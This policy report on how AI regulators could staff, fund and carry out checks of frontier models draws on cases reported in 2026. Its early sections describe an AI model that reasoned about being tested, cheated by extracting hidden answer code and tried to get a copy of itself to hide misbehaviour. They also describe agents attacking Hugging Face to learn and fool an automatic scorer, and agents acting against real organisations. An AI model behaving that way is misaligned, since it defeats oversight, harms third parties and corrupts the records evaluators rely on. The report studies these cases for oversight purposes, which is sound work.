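A model may behave better, or simply differently, when it appears to recognise a test. METR (2026) found that Sol often reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

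Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym went further and looked for ways to falsify the record of their work. They did so because they expected the automatic scorer to read it, as their written reasoning shows. Wijk and colleagues found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the records they examined. As far as they could tell, OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents were trying to fool. A regulator that asks a developer for its raw test records, as the EU's code allows, would still have to verify them.

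METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol's misbehaviour, which was fairly obvious. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because training might have taught the model to hide it. METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests can't rule this out, and that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

OpenAI's partial remedy is to take real conversations that users had with an older model and have the new model write the last reply. This should look less like a test to the new model. When OpenAI tried the method on GPT-5.5, the predicted rates of unsafe answers typically differed from the actual rates by a factor of 1.2. Few outsiders have the user conversations that the method requires.

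### Deciding what counts as success

METR also tried to measure Sol's time horizon on programming tasks at a 50% success rate. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts.

| How METR scores an attempt with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
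|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same test runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes most of the evidence about long tasks. METR did not consider any of the estimates a robust measurement.

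A developer that reported only 11.3 hours would have followed METR's standard method. An official could not tell how little that figure meant without also knowing how often the model had cheated and what the figure would have been under the other rules.

### Leaving things out

Selective reporting is difficult to document because outsiders rarely know what is missing. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noticed a clear gap in OpenAI's 37-page report on the break-in, which did not include the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. The omission matters because METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about it.

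Developers can also influence what outside testers publish. METR tested OpenAI's Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post. The same condition applied to METR's earlier post on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR says the review did not change its conclusions about Sol, and it thinks companies have good reason to protect trade secrets. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as formal oversight.

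### What outside testers found

Outside testers broadly agreed with OpenAI about what Sol could do. OpenAI rated Sol High for biological and chemical risk, and SecureBio found that the model outscored every human expert on all four knowledge tests SecureBio ran. The agreement was narrower on the automation of AI research. OpenAI put Sol below its High threshold, while METR concluded only that Sol was below the higher Critical threshold. METR's own measurement had failed, so it based this conclusion partly on test scores from OpenAI.

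The results on safeguards differed more. OpenAI called its safeguards for GPT-5.6 its most robust yet. It had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. After Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested it on a mixture of harmless and high-risk biology questions. Sol answered 99% of the harmless ones properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

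Both findings can be true, because OpenAI was looking for ways around its safeguards, while SecureBio was checking which questions the safeguards block in the first place. OpenAI may also have chosen to answer some questions that SecureBio considers too dangerous to answer. But an official who had read only about the 700,000 hours would probably have expected a better result than 66%.

UK AISI's conclusion about Anthropic's Mythos Preview depended on which version it tested, so an official who relied on the first result would soon have been out of date. UK AISI first gave the model up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack, and it was still improving when it reached the limit. It failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but UK AISI pointed out that it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure revealed little about its skill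 with industrial systems. Anthropic later supplied a newer version, which completed both Cooling Tower and another simulated attack, The Last Ones, as McFadyen and colleagues note.

METR put Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to the news site The Decoder. MCNAIR could question Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons and the later Mythos 5.1, but it could not rerun the tests because it had only public evidence.

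### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI took some time to realise what its agents were doing. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff on call decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. All this comes from OpenAI's own report, in which the company admits it could have responded sooner.

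OpenAI also invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

Investigators found that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents was larger than outsiders had thought. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that earlier accounts described one or two agents.

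The investigation also changed the explanation of the attack. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. Keeping the answers more secure would therefore not have removed the main reason for the attack. Many of the agents that started to cheat had tasks that ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally made impossible. So a flawed question can encourage misconduct as well as distort a score.

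The three researchers still depended heavily on OpenAI. It set the scope of their work, which excluded the company's own investigation and planned fixes, and it could remove private information from their report. After they pointed out that the first records it gave them were incomplete, it supplied a fuller set and invited them back. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions took account of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, though they stand by their conclusions.

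Air accident investigators can usually demand the evidence they need, but these researchers had to rely on an invitation. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation, including into whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

### The developers' side

Developers have good reasons to run their own tests. They know how they trained a model, can check whether the model has seen the test questions before, and can test it throughout development. Outsiders often get days or weeks to run their tests. They may also need the developer's help to test a model well. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its software for Sol.

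Developers also report unfavourable results. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said that the new models were more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though they still did so rarely. It also said that Sol was worse at refusing gory content and slightly more likely to overwrite users' data. OpenAI voluntarily published the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a test it had recommended. METR praised OpenAI for monitoring its own staff's agents and sharing what it found.

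Outside testers make mistakes too. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the British institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. AI agents in the test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

OpenAI's candour is a good reason to take its other results seriously. It is weaker evidence that nothing important is missing, because the company still decides what to disclose, and even an honest developer can miss the same flaw every time it runs a test.

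### How much is a second test worth?

The value of an outside test depends on whether it can catch what the developer's test missed. As an invented example, suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a developer's test passes 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test passes 855 of the 900 safe ones and 30 of the 100 dangerous ones. So 30 of the 885 models that pass, or about 3.4%, are dangerous.

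An outside tester then examines those 885 models with a different test that is just as accurate but whose errors are unrelated to those of the developer's test. Nine of the 30 dangerous models and about 812 of the safe ones pass, which lowers the risk that a model that passes is dangerous to about 1.1%. If the outside tester instead repeats the developer's method exactly, the same 885 models pass and the risk stays at 3.4%.

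The same made-up figures can show what happens in between, and what selective reporting could do.

| Testing | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test alone | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
| Second test with unrelated mistakes | 9 | 812 | 1.1% |
| Second test that misses 70% of the dangerous models the first one missed | 21 | 812 | 2.5% |
| Second test that repeats the first method | 30 | 855 | 3.4% |
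| Developer runs its test three times and reports only the best result | 66 | 900 | 6.8% |

If chance affects each run separately, as the last row assumes, hiding two bad results out of three doubles the risk that remains after a pass. Adding a second, independent test also wrongly fails another 43 safe models.

Real outside tests fall between the two extremes. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reproduced OpenAI's reported scores for GPT-5.4 to check its own set-up. The match was good evidence that OpenAI had reported the scores correctly, but it could not reveal that about 30% of the tasks were broken. SecureBio added more evidence by writing its own questions and testing Sol without refusals. An exact repeat is still worth doing because it can expose a careless or false report, a possibility the invented example rules out.

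## What staff would an AI regulator need?

An AI regulator needs staff who can design different tests from the developer's, because if it only repeats the developer's tests, it will repeat the developer's mistakes. It also needs staff to question the developer, inspect its premises and enforce the law. Following a single submission through the agency shows which staff are needed.

### Who checks what

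Suppose a company sends the agency its evidence about a new frontier model six weeks before release. The company rates the model below its threshold for biological and chemical weapons but above its threshold for cyberattacks, and argues that its safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable.

A case manager reads the whole submission and decides which claims matter most. This person doesn't need to know how to run the tests, but should notice what is missing. For example, the company may have tested one agent at a time while planning to sell software that runs hundreds together.

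A regulator needs a machine-learning engineer to work out what to ask a company, and a lawyer to turn the questions into a formal request. For example, a model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, so the engineer would ask which versions of it the company tried. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum fine for incomplete or misleading answers at 1% of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. It is easier to prove that an answer was incomplete if the question was precise, so the lawyer and the engineer have to write the questions together.

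A regulator needs a statistician to interpret companies' test results. Suppose a company's testers tried 300 times to get past the safeguards on biology and never succeeded. If the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance of 300 straight failures, so the result shows only that the rate is probably below 1%. A million attempts by users could still produce thousands of successes. The 300 attempts also have to resemble what real attackers would do, and only someone with experience of breaking safeguards can judge whether they do.

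Machine-learning engineers repeat the company's main tests. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of this kind of work in 2026, points out that the score alone can mislead. Evaluators have to read carefully through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning and answers to find out whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

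Biologists and chemists help the engineers design new tests. The agency needs both, since a virologist may be no better than any other scientist at judging a model's advice on making a toxic chemical. Cybersecurity specialists build simulated networks for the model to attack, with defences realistic enough for the results to indicate how it would perform against real networks.

Security inspectors visit the company to see who can copy the model's weights and what happens when a monitoring tool raises an alarm. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff saw a warning and let the test continue. Inspectors could hardly have learned that from a document filed in advance.

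If something goes wrong after release, incident investigators reconstruct what happened from the company's records. An investigation team needs staff who can read an agent's logs, and the power to demand those logs. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests that the White House study whether to seek subpoena powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents.

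The form of the rules affects how experienced these people must be. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as a duty to make models safe, and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. They accept that principles cost more to enforce, because someone has to decide in each case whether the company has done enough. A new agency would therefore need its most experienced staff at the start, before it has had much time to recruit them.

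### What an agency can borrow

Other parts of government already employ some of these specialists.

| Specialist | In-house or shared? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Case managers and lawyers | In-house | They make the agency's decisions and defend them in court |
| Machine-learning engineers | In-house | Almost every step needs them, often at short notice |
| Statisticians | Mostly in-house | Other agencies have good ones, but they would have to learn how AI tests go wrong |
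| Biologists and chemists | A few in-house, the rest shared | Defence and health laboratories have the wider range of skills |
| Nuclear weapons specialists | Shared | Very few people may lawfully see the information |
| Cybersecurity specialists | Both | The agency needs its own for routine tests and can borrow those who study hostile states |
| Security inspectors | Shared at first | National security agencies already do similar inspections |
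| Incident investigators | A small core in-house | An investigation has to start before the company changes its systems |

The Institute for Progress expects the American testing centre to develop its tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons with the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy. Secrecy is as good a reason for this as cost, because an examiner judging whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon must know the right answer, which is usually classified. The questions may also be sensitive, since a list of them could reveal which steps the government considers hardest.

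Most developers' employees lack clearance to see such material, so even an honest company can't fully run this test by itself. Secrecy probably matters less in biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is published, though an intelligence agency may know which methods hostile groups have tried.

Borrowed experts help only if someone in the agency can tell them what to look for and act on the answer. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear agency could call on a large technical organisation, but few of its own decision-makers were specialists. A weapons laboratory also has its own work, and may not release its staff when three companies launch models in the same month. An AI regulator would be safer with at least one or two people of its own in each field.

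### Access to the model

The agency's testers need several versions of the model because they should test it with and without its refusals and filters, as SecureBio did. For some questions, they also have to train the model further, as someone who stole the weights could, or study its internal calculations.

According to Christoph, the European Commission's right of access to models can include source code and a connection for sending the model questions. The Commission can also appoint independent experts from the Act's scientific panel to evaluate the model. Access is much less useful if the company chooses which version to provide, so the agency's engineers have to specify the one they want.

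The agency can run many tests through a connection to the company's servers. But the company may be able to see the questions, so the agency can't run classified tests this way. The Federation of American Scientists points out that other tests need the model's full weights. For those, the agency has to run the model on its own computers, which then become a target for foreign spies.

The federation says the centre could not safely hold the weights without secure computers. It proposes a core facility cut off from outside networks and built to Security Level 5, a standard from the research organisation RAND for withstanding attacks by the most capable states. Less sensitive tests could run on computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The federation estimates that setting up the whole centre would cost $155–275 million.

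Isolation can also protect the public from agents that act outside a test, as some of UK AISI's did in July 2026.

### Enough time before release

SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra in 18 days because it already had testers and methods. The Federation of American Scientists allows more than 18 months for its proposed centre to reach full capacity.

Even a well-prepared agency will struggle to review a model it first hears about three weeks before release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models based on how the FAA certifies aircraft, would start the review before training. The company would describe the planned model, its training timetable and how fast it expected the model's abilities to grow, and the regulator would verify the company's security. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment for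 each. Tests of the partly trained model could show whether its abilities were growing as predicted.

The reviewers would then have months to prepare instead of weeks. But the company would have to reveal its plans much earlier, and a leak could help its competitors. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends strict controls on the regulator's own staff and information. An agency without licensing powers could still ask for a test plan during training, and the plan would reveal far less.

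### Two estimates of the total

The Institute for Progress produced the most detailed public costing. It covers CAISSI (then called CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. The institute listed the tasks that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave the centre and estimated the staff and other costs for each. It consulted people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its results with staffing at bodies such as UK AISI.

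It priced two versions of the centre. A limited centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests for the main dangers and write baseline standards. An equipped centre, at $84 million a year, would carry out all its assigned tasks, test models more often and work with the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI projects.

Dividing each of these budgets by the institute's cost per employee gives an estimate of the number of staff. The institute allows about $350,000 for each employee, including benefits and other employment costs, and adds 10% for overhead. It then adds 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants and another 8% for computing. The total is about $454,000 per employee ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18).

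| | Limited centre | Equipped centre |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $26 million | $84 million |
| Staff implied by the ratios | about 57 | about 185 |
| Staff costs | $20.0 million | $64.7 million |
| Overhead | $2.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |

A second route gives a slightly lower number for the equipped centre. The institute divides the main work into four parts:

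- $3.5 million for bringing expertise into government
- $24.6 million for developing tests and standards
- $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running tests
- $10.2 million for sharing results and working with industry and other countries.

These add up to $52 million, or about 149 people at $350,000 each. The institute allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which brings the total to between 163 and 173. So the equipped centre would have between 160 and 185 people. The institute uses one salary for everybody, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior scientists, so the true mix of staff could differ.

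The European estimate comes from the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports the recommendation but not the calculation behind it. Early on, the office aimed for about 160 staff in total, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* warned in 2025 that even this might be too few. Pour Demain's figure is much more demanding because it counts only people supervising general-purpose models. In 2026 the office had more than 140 staff, but only a little over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*.

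The American and European estimates are close, but this is weak evidence that either is right, because the two bodies do different jobs. CAISSI would spend a good deal on standards and international work and needs no staff to impose fines. The EU AI Office has to investigate companies and defend its decisions. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in 2026, may have added to the office's work. As Christoph described the draft in May, the office would also supervise AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, and AI in the largest online platforms.

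The Federation of American Scientists proposes 80 to 150 technical staff and a budget of $67–155 million a year, or roughly $0.8–1 million per technical employee. The institute spends about $560,000 for each of the 149 people in its four main areas. Secure computing may explain part of the difference. The federation would assign 40–60% of the staff to technical research and 25–35% to security work, including attempts to misuse the models. Another 15–20% would be support staff, a group that includes lawyers as well as people working on procurement, computer management and administration. That seems to leave too few lawyers for an agency that expects to fight companies in court.

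All three groups were arguing for larger public bodies, so they had little reason to look for the smallest number that would do.

### Is 8% enough for computing?

For the equipped centre, 8% is $5.7 million a year, which would rent about 217 advanced AI chips all year if each cost $3 an hour. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a secure testing cluster needs 128 to 512 chips. The limited centre could afford only about 67. Chips in a highly secure building would cost more, and the institute's costing includes no separate sum for such a building.

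The length of the tasks matters even more. In line with UK AISI's rule of thumb, an agent might need 5 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour and 2 billion for one that takes a week. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, testing one model ten times on each of 100 hour-long tasks would cost $15,000. Doing the same with 100 week-long tasks would cost $6 million, more than the equipped centre's computing budget for a year.

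So 8% is probably enough for short tests but not for a thorough check of agents that can work for days. The agency could run the long tasks fewer times and accept less certain results. Or it could ask the developer to provide the computing power, but it would then depend on the developer's goodwill unless the law required developers to pay.

### What happens when more models arrive?

Staff numbers don't have to grow in proportion to the number of models, because one test can be used on many models. In the institute's costing, about 70 people develop tests and standards, and about 39 monitor AI and run the tests. If the number of models doubled, the second group might have to double too, which would increase the centre's total staff by about a fifth.

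That calculation depends on the tests lasting. The institute expects many of them to run for years before they need major changes, which would free the people who wrote them for other work. But the best score on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, more than tripled in eight months, and OpenAI no longer recommends the test. If dangerous-capability tests become outdated nearly as fast, the agency will need its test writers permanently.

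A regulator can also estimate its reviewers' workload directly. If each submission takes 15 specialists six weeks, and each person has 40 working weeks a year after leave and training, 20 submissions a year would keep 45 people busy and 40 submissions would keep 90 busy. These assumptions are not excessive, since each review would take 3,600 hours, compared with more than 250,000 for NuScale's first reactor.

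Models don't arrive at regular intervals, so an agency would sometimes need more staff than these averages. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks apart, so an agency would have been reviewing both at once. Four overlapping reviews would need 60 specialists, even if the yearly average were only 45.

An agency can reduce its workload by deciding which models need a full review. *Certified Safe* predicts that few will, because only very expensive models are likely to develop dangerous abilities, but it warns that a threshold based on training computation may require review of too many safe ones. GPT-Rosalind-6 had the same weights as an existing model, so its reviewers could have concentrated on the changed safeguards and the customers who would get access.

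### Do doctorates measure expertise?

Headcounts don't measure how good an agency's staff are. Anderson-Samways and colleagues compared American agencies by the share of employees with a doctorate, using government personnel data from March 2023. The Federal Reserve ranked at the 99th percentile, the Environmental Protection Agency at the 96th and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, at the 73rd.

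The measure takes little work to produce, is hard to manipulate quickly, and would reveal an agency with almost no scientists. But it does not count outside advisers, as its creators acknowledge, so it would have missed the specialists on the FDA's advisory committees. Its creators also had no separate figure for the FDA, only one for the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, a huge research organisation. The department's rank of 99 is therefore weak evidence about the FDA's drug reviewers.

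A high share of doctorates doesn't make an agency tough. The SEC ranked first in the same project's measure of fines against large companies, while the NRC, at the 88th percentile for doctorates, ranked only 48th for fines. This comparison is also rough, because a nuclear regulator can order a plant to shut down without fining anyone. The SEC relies heavily on lawyers, whose law degrees American personnel records generally list separately from doctorates.

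For an AI regulator, counting doctorates would work reasonably well for biologists and chemists, who usually need one to lead research. It would work poorly for machine-learning engineers and security testers, many of whom learned their work in companies. It also doesn't measure whether someone's knowledge is current. It would include a researcher who finished a doctorate in 2018 and has never tested an AI agent, but might exclude an engineer who spent the past two years testing agents.

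The agency would learn more by testing its reviewers directly. It could insert known errors into an old submission, such as a broken scoring rule or a model given too few tools, and count how many the reviewers found.

### Could AI do the reviewing?

AI tools can already help staff read test output. If an agency runs 1,000 tests and each produces 200 pages, staff have 200,000 pages to read. At 40 pages an hour, that takes 5,000 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for 21 people. If an AI tool picked out the most suspicious 5%, one person could read those pages in about the same time.

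The tool might also compare the submission with the law's requirements, recalculate the scores, and look for conclusions that go beyond the company's results. A good statistician could then spend the time saved on judging whether the test measured the right thing, which is harder. Similar tools could draft new tests for engineers and scientists to correct.

It is less clear how far to trust the other 95%. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the review that relied more on AI found about four-fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did. The Hugging Face investigators and some FDA employees also found their AI tools unreliable. These tools will probably improve, and human reviewers miss things too, especially late in a long document. But if every reviewer uses the same tool, an error it makes can affect every case.

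Other jobs are harder to hand over to AI. An AI tool can analyse a company's security logs, but someone still has to verify that the logs are complete and talk to the staff who keep them. An official also has to take responsibility for allowing or recalling a model and explain the decision to a court. So AI might save more time for people who run tests and read results than for inspectors, lawyers and senior scientists. In the institute's costing, only about a fifth of the equipped centre's staff run tests or monitor AI, though test writers would also save some time.

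The best tools come from the companies that the agency regulates. If an agency used a developer's model to check that developer's next one, the two might share a weakness from similar training and, for example, make the same error in biology. The developer could also change the tool without warning, or infer from the agency's questions what investigators suspected. Using a rival's tool makes a shared weakness less likely but may expose one company's secrets to another.

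An agency could avoid most of these problems by running an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, on its own computers. The developer could not see the agency's questions or change the agency's copy later. Such a model may be weaker than the one under review, and its developer may also be a regulated company, so the agency would have to test whether it catches planted errors and have people check a random sample of the results it passed. The agency would also need enough specialists to do the work without the model, because somebody has to write the planted errors and recognise a correct answer.

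## How much technical capacity do the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have now?

As of December 2026, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union each have a public body that examines frontier models, but none of these bodies has both a large team of testers and the legal power to demand evidence. The British institute has the most specialists, but it can test only what developers agree to show it. The EU AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models and fine companies, but only a little over 40 people work in its safety unit. The American centre, CAISSI, has the smallest budget of the three, no power to compel anyone and no permanent director.

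### The American centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published that month, reports that many people rate the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

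Developers choose whether to let the centre test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already in its voluntary programme when Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies saw working with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures. Later in May the Commerce Department removed the description of the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

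The American centre is small, though its exact size is hard to establish. Transformer says the British institute has more than three times as many staff. If that compares technical staff, of whom the British have 100 or more, the American centre would have roughly 30. Its funding of $15 million a year would pay for a similar number, about 33, at the Institute for Progress's cost of $454,000 per person. Both figures are estimates, and the centre would be larger if Transformer was comparing all staff.

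Published figures for its budget range from $10 million to $15 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reaches about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government computer projects. Because a temporary loan is a poor basis for permanent jobs, the lower figure better indicates how many scientists the centre can keep.

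The administration has asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14% (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A budget of $28 million would pay for about 60 people, close to the size of the Institute for Progress's limited centre. The money would fund testing for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats, as well as the study of Chinese models. Under the request, the centre would also be expected to speed up innovation and spread American AI around the world. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar pair of duties before Congress broke it up.

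A budget request is only a proposal to Congress. In November, more than five weeks into fiscal 2027, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* still reported the centre's funding as $10 million a year.

### What happened to the centre in 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) quotes a department official as saying that Fall's appointment had always been interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks. They still had not named one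 by November, according to AP.

In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre had already published several, including one on 1 May of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He wrote that the centre's public work had shown developers the security weaknesses in Chinese models and helped other researchers, and he asked the officials to let the centre publish as much as possible.

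The administration may have had good reasons for some of this secrecy. A report on how well a model can attack computer networks could help an attacker choose which model to steal or misuse. On 2 June President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring that ability. But secrecy protects much less when a report covers a model like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and test.

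The June order also shows that CAISSI is only part of American technical capacity. The NSA has a great deal of expertise in cyberattacks, so comparing CAISSI's budget with the British institute's understates what the US government can find out about such attacks. This applies less to biology, which the classified process does not cover.

The government has also shown that it can act against a model, though its testers had little to do with the decision. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre had apparently tested the Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders in which the centre had only a marginal role. No law requires them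 to consult the centre or to explain why they disagree with its findings.

### Closer to the White House

In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A Reuters summary carried by CNA says they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. AP gave a slightly different account on 8 November, citing two anonymous former officials who said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

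Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that would embarrass it or the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security. He thinks this favours secrecy and neglects risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His concern about secrecy has some support. In August the administration reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, according to Nolan (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies in the discussions were largely working from memory, and that the framework had no process for telling the public about incidents before a model's release.

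Others told AP that the move could make the centre more prominent and bring it more money. This argument is serious because the centre had little influence over the Mythos decision while it was inside NIST, and a president can make better use of a test result when someone who understands it is present.

The British institute also works close to its country's leader. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser, which Transformer describes as a source of influence. Unlike CAISSI, however, the British institute still publishes. When the FDA's leaders approved aducanumab against their statistician's advice, outsiders could read the statistician's review and decide whom to believe. If the White House overrules CAISSI, people outside government may not find out.

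The move may also have changed less than it appeared to. Six months earlier, according to CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre, which would be around the time Burns was removed. The centre therefore lost its director and its freedom to publish while it was still formally part of the Commerce Department, so restoring the old reporting line would not by itself bring back either.

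The centre's role has become less clear since Trump and the AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact in September. After a meeting on 4 December, the White House said that an independent committee to judge companies' compliance would first meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asked AP what government testing is for if the companies arrange all this themselves.

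### Bills to write the centre into law

Congress has never passed a law setting out the centre's duties, so an administration can change or close it without Congress's approval. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for the AI Security and Innovation Act. The bill would give the centre a legal basis and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

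The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call quotes him saying that nobody could yet know the right amount, while Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that prevented the committee from going above $20 million. That ceiling is lower than the $28 million the administration requested for 2027. At the Institute for Progress's cost per employee, $20 million would support about 44 people and $100 million about 220. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

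A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish and might help it attract staff who want a secure job, but it would not oblige anyone to act on a test result. The bill would also require a study of whether the centre needs more authority and whether it should leave NIST. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose is economic growth. A larger draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would have taken the centre out of NIST and had it license private auditors.

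Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. Trahan is now reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may proceed without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would require more reporting of safety incidents and would override only state AI laws weaker than the federal one. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a group on AI safety, which plans to investigate the causes of incidents and brief Congress, and will need technical advice to do so. Any bill that does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

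### The British institute

The UK founded its institute in 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Transformer reported in 2025 that the institute began with £100 million, more than twice the EU AI Office's €46.5 million. By its own count, the institute has 100 or more technical staff.

Two comparisons with CAISSI suggest that the British institute's budget is now $80–90 million a year, or about £60–67 million. AP says CAISSI's $10 million is about one-eighth of what the British institute receives, which implies about $80 million. Transformer's July article puts CAISSI's funding at $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times that, which implies a little under $90 million. The two articles therefore disagree mainly about the American budget. The British figure is close to the $84 million that the Institute for Progress estimated for a fully equipped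 American centre.

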